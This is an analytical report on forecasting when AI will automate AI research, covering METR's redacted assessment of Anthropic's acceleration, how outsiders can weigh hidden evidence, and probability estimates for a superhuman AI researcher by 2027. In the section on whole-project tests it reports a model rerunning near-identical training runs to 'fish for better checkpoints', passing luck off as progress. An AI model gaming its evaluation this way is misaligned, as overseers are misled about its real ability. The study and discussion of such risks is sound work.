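The group's new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model did. Most of the change came from better modelling of AI's help with research rather than from new evidence. The group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Lifland then moved the median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 in his own forecast, mainly to allow for unnoticed mistakes. His range ran from 2027 to 2085.

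Eleven months later, the same input, AI's effect on research, moved the forecast earlier. According to Zvi, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland to move his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The two revisions concern different milestones, but anyone who uses the model should treat that input as its most important uncertainty and the dates as conditional on it.

### Checks before relying on a trend

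The first step is to establish what has been driving the trend. Much of the growth in time horizons comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. This is a good reason to expect faster progress on METR's software tasks than on jobs where success takes months to judge.

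The next question is whether the trend's driver can keep growing. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued in early 2026 that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing. A company can increase that share tenfold from 1%, but can only double it from 50%. By November the slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's data. Other causes may have taken over, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi, notes that OpenAI's basic training has started improving again too. Growth from reinforcement learning's rising share is still limited, and the forecast also covered 2027.

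A reader can estimate how much a slowdown would delay a forecast. If half of the growth in time horizons comes from extra computing power, and the growth of computing power falls by half, the trend slows by a quarter. The doubling time then rises from 3.6 months to 4.8, and AI reaches month-long tasks in about 13 months instead of 9.5. Even a serious slowdown in building data centres would delay that milestone by only a few months, unless the other causes of growth weakened as well.

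The last check is to fit the data another way, as METR did in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If so, the times for those tasks are too short and horizons have been growing faster than the graph shows.

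If the estimate of the current horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date shifts by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace and eight at the old one. Allowing for that error and for both doubling times, AI should reach month-long tasks like METR's between spring 2027 and early 2029. For research work like OpenAI's, the 50% horizon is closer to two hours, so the same target is 6.4 doublings away and the range is autumn 2028 to mid-2030. Switching from METR's tasks to this research work moves the date by more than a year, more than any of the alternative fits does.

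## Claims that rest on evidence outsiders cannot see

The public can use most of the models on METR's time-horizon graph. AI companies do research with newer models that they haven't released, so the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is inside the companies. METR examined that evidence at Anthropic and published its conclusions on November 5, 2026, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. Readers have to decide how far to believe those conclusions when they can see only some of the evidence for them.

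### What METR examined and found

Anthropic has set a warning line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.) In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the line and invited METR to look into that claim.

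METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some 15 interviews. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it saw. The list includes test scores for unreleased models with sample tasks and answers, records of how efficient training had become, spending on AI agents, and notes on which employees were responsible for which advances. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

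METR's main public measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR compared how fast the company's models had climbed this index before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
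| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, and anyone who looked only at public models would have missed the fastest progress.

A speed-up is the ratio of the new pace to the old one, so an error in either distorts it. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. If the recorded old pace was about a quarter below the true one, a real speed-up of 1.4 would look like 1.9. METR's other explanation for the 1.4 is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If so, the rivals' scores are the misleading ones.

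METR guesses, with low confidence, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the extra pace comes from AI, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that the company didn't speed up by increasing its training compute (the computing power used to train models) faster than before. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

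Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the following 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and saw no clear obstacle. This is the least secure of its main findings, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

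All of these figures describe well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, none met the standard for employees, which is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

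### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of how quickly training methods are improving, details of possible obstacles, and forecasts. METR says some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they hide. It concludes the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

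ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

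Both reasons are believable, but a company with something to hide would give the same ones, so they shouldn't change a reader's opinion much. It matters more whether the evidence was withheld before or after METR reached its conclusion. If Anthropic had kept unfavourable data from METR, METR's conclusion could be badly wrong. But most of the redacted evidence had already influenced that conclusion, so removing it only prevented readers from seeing METR's reasons.

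It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have wanted. A company about to sell shares benefits from seeming to pull ahead. But a twofold speed-up is Anthropic's own warning threshold, and announcing that it had crossed it would bring obligations and unwelcome attention.

Anthropic's August report shows what an outside reader can catch with access to the private version. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more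 informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may well have been true, but it made a close judgment sound certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning line. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public report.

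### How independent METR is

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepted free tokens (units of AI use) from Anthropic, which it used mostly to analyse data for the assessment. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have also given it access and tokens.

Access is probably a stronger source of pressure than tokens. METR can't do this kind of work without a company's permission, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. A company pays the firm that audits its accounts, but that firm has a legal right to see the books, which METR did not have. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion, so we can't assume the result would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic's claims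 about that division remain unaudited.

Evaluators can also have personal ties to the companies they assess. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Evaluators and AI companies hire from the same small group of specialists, so disclosure and review by colleagues can limit such conflicts but not eliminate them.

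METR's past behaviour offers some reassurance. When Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, its conclusion on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) pointed out in a review that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each person is 6% of the sample. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make and no longer objected to the presentation, but it still asked for a bigger sample and other kinds of evidence. METR was also not looking for a dramatic result in November. Zvi notes that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and a finding that surprises the people who made it is less likely to be wishful thinking.

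METR might lean towards alarm, because it exists to warn people about AI and its donors presumably care about the same dangers. But it also produced the best-known evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down.

### Ranking evidence by what outsiders can check

Evidence about AI progress inside companies falls into roughly four kinds. Here they run from the easiest for an outsider to check to the hardest:

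| Evidence | Example | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test of a released model | Epoch AI's index | The questions, the method and often the score itself | That the company didn't train the model on the test |
| Private data examined by an independent group | METR's estimate of 1.9 times | Who looked, for how long and with what conflicts of interest | The data, and the group's judgement |
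| Company statement | Eight times as much merged code per person | Whether it is consistent with the company's other statements | The count, and the choice of what to count |
| Staff estimates | Twelvefold productivity | Sometimes the wording of the question | The memory and judgement of each person who answered |

Assurance varies widely within the second row. An auditor who chose what to inspect and published most of the data would provide almost as much assurance as a public test, while one who saw only a company's summary would provide little more than a company statement. METR's assessment is somewhere in between, with very good access but poor disclosure.

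A number can make a company's claim look more solid than it is. Anthropic published its code figures in a post about how its models help build their successors. Tom's Hardware points out that the figures were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public. To its credit, Anthropic added a caveat about the eightfold figure.

Evidence that is easy to check may not be relevant. A public test can't measure a model that the public doesn't have, and even for a model the public knows about, two indexes can disagree. Todd reported that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend on Epoch's index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used Anthropic's scores, which include internal benchmarks, and found that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Internal tests may capture skills that public ones miss,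 but a company can train towards its own tests, perhaps without meaning to. When easily checked evidence and private evidence disagree, a reader should move their estimate only part of the way towards the private figure.

### Why staff estimates come last

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

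Suppose half the time it takes to improve a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments to finish. A project that used to take 100 days would take 50 ÷ 12 + 50, or about 54 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, the project would still take 50 days, so the speed-up could not exceed two. The employees could therefore be right about their own work even if METR is right that the company is progressing only about twice as fast.

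Insiders could also be wrong about their own work, as programmers were in METR's 2025 trial. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the trial's summary. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

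A task that would take 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 80. They underestimated their time by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the twelvefold estimate by 1.5 to get eight would not be a valid correction, because the developers in the trial used tools from early 2025 on familiar code where they needed little help, while the estimate concerns people doing different work with much better models. The trial does show that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, even after finishing the work.

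METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that developers who had returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took only 4% less time. METR distrusted these results because many developers now refused to do some tasks without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the experiment missed its largest benefits. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but couldn't say by how much. Such refusals will also make it harder for anyone to run an unbiased trial on the models of 2026.

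Another approach is to work backwards from what people produce. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, asked what Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies about its researchers' total output, given that coding is only part of their job. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. But this assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

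Some of the confusion comes from ambiguous questions. When Anthropic employees estimated a fourfold boost from Mythos Preview, they might have meant several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a precise definition. A fourfold boost means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a boost of that size very unlikely. A survey that used this definition and went to the same people every few months would be more useful than a Slack poll. Even if people always exaggerate, a change in their answers could still be informative.

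### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

METR studied one company, Anthropic, at Anthropic's invitation. In November OpenAI released data showing a much smaller speed-up on a similar measure, which is consistent with METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. This suggests that "AI progress has doubled in speed" is too broad a summary, even if everything METR found at Anthropic is correct.

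OpenAI also published a record of its pretraining loss, a type of data Anthropic had kept private. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from November 2026, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual rules relating loss to computing power implied a slowdown.

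That sevenfold figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 1.9, because a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain on benchmarks. The figure alone also can't establish whether AI caused the improvement. Anyone can redo METR's calculation from the published numbers and dispute where the trend changed, but they have to trust OpenAI that the measurements are accurate and that the code was new to the models. OpenAI's two sets of data also point to different amounts of acceleration, which is a good reason not to treat either as a measure of the company's overall progress.

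Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* covers an October 2026 report in which the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reports that, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

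The two statements could both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. AI would then be a major cause of its gains even though its progress was not accelerating. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term loosely, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. Until the company explains, the October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, because it gave figures that can be compared with later ones.

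### How far the report should move a reader

Rodriguez called METR's findings possibly the scariest AI report she had seen, and said they had changed the minds of experts who thought self-improving AI was further off. Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of this report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Zvi believes the hidden evidence probably makes the case stronger, because METR relied on that evidence most, and the published figures are only the part METR could show.

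Brinsa complains that the public got a verdict without the evidence. Someone who agrees can point out that the published range includes 1.1, barely a speed-up, and that the 80% attributed to AI is a guess whose main support is hidden. METR also admits that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers disagreed about how to fit it together. Another group might have estimated 1.4 from the same data.

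Both sides make reasonable points, but they are partly talking about different claims. The first is that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up by at least half. Suppose a reader gave this a 30% chance before November, and thinks METR would report a doubling 70% of the time if the claim were true and 15% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4.7, so the reader should now be 67% sure.

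A more suspicious reader might think there is a one-in-four chance that METR's judgement is worthless here, meaning it would have reported a doubling half the time whatever the truth was. The probability of the report is then 65% if the claim is true and 24% if it is false. The ratio falls to about 2.7, and the reader's belief in the claim rises from 30% to 54%. Serious doubts about METR weaken the evidence, but a reader would need to be nearly certain that its judgement was worthless to ignore the report altogether.

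The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration justifies a smaller change in belief. Readers can see the growth in test scores on a graph, but their only evidence about its cause is METR's guess, a few interviews, and polls that METR itself distrusts. It is even less certain whether the acceleration will feed on itself. METR saw no obstacle in the data it was shown, but that data wouldn't include an obstacle that appears only later.

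A reader should also avoid counting the hidden evidence twice. METR already took it into account in its estimate of about two. Raising that estimate to three on the assumption that the redacted pages must be alarming would rely on evidence the reader doesn't have.

### Disclosure short of full release

Anthropic could make these claims easier to check without publishing its training methods. McCandlish promised a further report with the company's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against its warning line. That report would help most if it included material outsiders could use to test METR's conclusion, such as each unreleased model's scores on public benchmarks.

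METR could also show how much its estimate depends on hidden evidence. It already lists the subjects it couldn't discuss, and it could add whether each one raised or lowered its estimate without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. For example, METR might say that the public evidence alone would have supported an estimate of 1.5 and the private evidence raised it to 2. Readers who distrust the private evidence could then use 1.5.

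A second independent team could read the same 100 pages and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. This would be especially useful because METR thinks the evidence is open to interpretation. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess several companies regularly and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. That would make companies easier to compare, but the same people would still be judging the evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Zvi supports this and thinks lawmakers should see the full report. Members of Congress couldn't easily redo the analysis, but they could hire people who can, and they wouldn't need the company's goodwill to get access.

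Commercial secrets also lose value over time, so Anthropic could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report now and agree to release the redacted passages after, say, two years. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if even one character of the document changes. Once the passages were released, anyone could use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited the report in the meantime.

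The forecasts METR saw, in which Anthropic predicted how a future model would score, could come out much sooner. If Anthropic publishes a hash of them now and the forecasts themselves when it releases the model, outsiders can find out within months how well the company predicts its own progress. Any future assessment should also publish its agreed scope at the start. Then, if a company drops a check halfway through, as Anthropic did with computing power, everyone will know what it had agreed to and can ask why it changed its mind.

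## Assessing one open claim from start to finish

Well-informed people disagree about whether a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027, almost 13 months away. The claim matters now because Lifland and colleagues argue that, if they are right, AI companies urgently need to pause or slow down. Most of the probabilities below are illustrative, and readers with different judgements can substitute their own.

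### Writing the claim down

No company will really choose between an all-AI research staff and the world's best researchers without AI, so a checkable version of the claim needs something a judge can look at:

> By December 31, 2027, at least one company will have an AI system, released or not, that can carry out AI research projects without human help, from choosing a question to producing a finished result, at least as well as the world's best researchers could without AI. An outside team with access to the company's records will judge by the end of 2028 whether this happened, using 20 projects that the team picks.

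The judges could also use a list from Epoch AI, which divides a leading company's research into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Requiring a high score in every category would rule out a system that runs experiments very well but can't choose which ones to run.

The verdict waits an extra year because a company could finish a superhuman researcher in December 2027 and keep it secret, either to protect its lead or to avoid the safety obligations that such a system would bring. METR learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic only because the company gave it access. A company could also exaggerate by leaving out failed attempts or help from people. Disclosure is already patchy. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and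 colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

This version drops the AI Futures Project's condition that nobody deliberately slows down, so a long pause, which is possible, would probably make it false. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, though Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

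### What the November forecasters predicted

Lifland and colleagues reached their forecast by several methods. Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, has a median of February 2027. These results support the forecast less than their agreement suggests, because most of the methods start from data about Anthropic.

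In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a bigger change of mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument relies heavily on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could solve almost no problems in a school competition, and in 2026 it solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI companies need the ability less than mathematicians do, because they mainly want to know which training method works, while mathematicians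 want to understand. Patel therefore thinks a company would gain a great deal from a system that kept trying out and combining existing ideas.

This is a good reason to think that an AI researcher doesn't need a great theorist's imagination. But a computer can check a formal proof step by step, while a company has to test a training method with expensive experiments whose results vary by chance.

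A reader of Patel's who uses AI daily at work said he was seeing nothing like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and says it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Both men would therefore expect the reader's experience, and it is weak evidence about AI research.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who helped write Mechanize's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, is more doubtful. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records his discussion with Kokotajlo, published on November 27. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and he saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert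 before 2029. He isn't convinced that AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power could keep finding improvements large enough to make about ten years of progress in six months.

Ramez Naam also doubts the feedback loop, arguing that it is 5 to 10 times too weak. For example, suppose a loop sustains itself only if every 10% improvement in AI leads to another 10%. A loop 5 to 10 times weaker would add only 1% or 2%, then a fraction of that, so the original 10% would never grow beyond 12.5%. If Naam is right, an explosion is unlikely to follow soon after AI takes over research. But a superhuman researcher could still arrive in 2027, because the straight-line method gives that year without assuming any further speed-up from AI.

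The forecasting company FutureSearch has answered a question that will be easier to settle. It gives about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its own thresholds for AI-driven research by the end of 2027. The company's Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of the two. The table sets these forecasts beside Zvi's and Scott Alexander's:

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | By | Chance |
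|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 | Over 50% |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | End of 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | No figure given |
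| Erdil | Intelligence explosion, producing AI better than any expert | End of 2028 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Alexander (June 2026) | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | 25% |
| FutureSearch | Google DeepMind reports crossing a threshold | End of 2027 | About 31% |

Only the first three rows are close enough to compare directly. Reading "over 50%" as 55% and Zvi's answer as 45%, then averaging them with Erdil's 20%, Alexander's 25% and FutureSearch's 31%, gives 35%, which doesn't answer any of the five questions.

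Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 is the easiest estimate to misuse. If an explosion requires a superhuman AI researcher first, he must give at least a 20% chance to such a researcher by then. He could give it 25% and think an explosion would very probably follow, or give it 40% and think an explosion would follow half the time. In either case, we still wouldn't know his estimate for 2027. Similarly, an AI Futures Project author who gives 65% to AI that beats experts at virtually everything must give at least about 65% to a superhuman AI researcher.

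Alexander's forecast is about what AI could do, but readers of Astral Codex Ten offered him bets on employment in 2027. He had separately given a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them. One reader multiplied this by the 25% he gave the capability forecast and got a 1 in 16 chance of AI doing half of those jobs by 2030. A bet on jobs would therefore be about a much less likely outcome than the capability he forecast.

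### Tests of AI on whole research projects

Two groups have directly tested whether AI can do research from start to finish. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the AI agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave each paper's questions to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

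They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

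Twelve of the study's co-authors had made predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, so the rejections didn't surprise them much. But 9 of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and that didn't happen. The experiment therefore gives some support to both sides. Its main weaknesses are that it covered only two papers and that the reviewers knew an AI had written them. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

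In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test that depended less on reviewers' opinions. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a training method, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much slower its method was. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A lucky experiment can therefore look like a discovery, which is the problem with comparing AI research to mathematics, where a lucky guess can't pass as a formal proof.

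Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still didn't match it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. Owen and Bye nevertheless say progress has been exceptionally fast and that these models do far better than those from a year earlier.

OpenAI's researchers give a more favourable picture. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that those who did the basic training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited humans with all of its core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named.

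OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher uses a similar question, but the answer would have to be 100%. The remaining 60% may be the hardest to replace, because those people would choose and check the agents' work.

### Two starting points and three pieces of evidence

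**The record of similar forecasts suggests a starting probability of about 10%.** Only one of AI Forecast Ledger's five settled forecasts came true. Of the 12 in *2025 in AI predictions*, only one was fully correct, and it came from a sceptic. Both collections favour striking predictions, but the comparison is still fair because this claim is as striking as any of them.

**Specialists' forecasts from before METR's report suggest a chance of about 25%.** In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Both must have put the chance by the end of 2027 below 50%, and 25% is a rough guess at their average. Most other forecasters would have given a lower number, but few had studied the question as closely.

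Three pieces of evidence can then move both starting points:

1. **AI is speeding up research inside the companies.** Suppose METR would find a doubling of Anthropic's pace, mostly due to AI, 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3.
2. **AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics.** This might have a 75% chance if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. It would deserve more on its own, but the improvements behind it probably also explain part of Anthropic's speed-up.
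3. **AI failed the tests of open-ended research.** Even if a superhuman researcher is coming in 2027, the models of mid-2026 could easily have failed. Suppose the chance of such clear failures was 45% in that case and 90% otherwise. The ratio is 0.5.

The first item covers much more than METR's report. Anthropic says Claude was leading over 26% of the company's research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February, and OpenAI's researchers are using far more AI than they did in spring. These are mostly further signs of the same thing, so they shouldn't be counted separately. The new forecasts from Lifland and Patel shouldn't be either, because they are partly reactions to it. The third item likewise combines evidence from Kirgis and colleagues, from Owen and Bye, and from Hong, who found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

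| Step | Starting from the record | Starting from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 25% |
| After the speed-up inside companies (× 3) | 25% | 50% |
| After mathematics (× 1.5) | 33% | 60% |
| After the failed tests (× 0.5) | 20% | 43% |
| After allowing for a slowdown | 17% | 35% |
| Chance that outsiders confirm it by the end of 2028 | 12% | 25% |

The fifth row assumes a 20% chance of an effective slowdown, which would cut the chance of a superhuman researcher to 5%. The last row assumes a 70% chance that outsiders would find out if one existed. A reader deciding whether to prepare should use 17% to 35%, but someone betting on the written claim should use 12% to 25%.

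Counting overlapping evidence separately would have outweighed everything else. A reader who started at 10% and gave METR's report, OpenAI's records, Lifland's revision and Patel's change of mind a likelihood ratio of 3 each would reach 90%. A sceptic who also started at 10% and gave each of the three failed tests a ratio of 0.5 would end at about 1%.

### Why two careful readers can end far apart

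Now suppose two readers both start from 25% and accept all the same facts. The first thinks that research taste improves along with coding and mathematics. The second thinks it is a separate skill that AI will learn slowly, because it can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good one. Their likelihood ratios might be:

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up inside companies | 5 | 1.5 |
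| Mathematics | 2 | 1 |
| Failed tests | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability, before allowing for a slowdown | 73% | 13% |

The gap is 60 percentage points, while the choice between the two starting points makes a difference of 23. The larger gap comes from a single belief about research taste, which affects every likelihood ratio in the table. The two readers would gain little from arguing about whether METR is honest or what Erdil's 20% means.

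They could look instead at whether AI can recognise good research. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts but mixed them in with minor complaints, so the agents treated all the complaints as about equally serious. A reliable AI judge would support the first reader's view, because companies could use it to train models to do better research, much as they now train them on checkable problems. The experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have seemed just as reliable.

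### Signs to watch for in 2027

Both readers should decide in advance what would change their minds. The thresholds and most of the dates below are suggestions:

| By | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| End of February | The report that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised shows progress at 2.5 times the old pace or more | It shows a pace below 1.5 times |
| End of May | OpenAI's agents complete two-thirds of research tasks that take people four to eight hours | They complete less than 45% |
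| End of June | In a repeat of Owen and Bye's test, a model matches a human method it has never seen | The best model achieves less than half the gain |
| End of June | In the larger study that Kirgis and colleagues plan, experts accept several papers | They reject them all for poor judgement again |
| End of September | OpenAI's researchers credit AI with most of the core ideas in a new model | They still credit people with nearly all of them |
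| Any time | OpenAI brings forward its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher | The leading companies begin a real slowdown |

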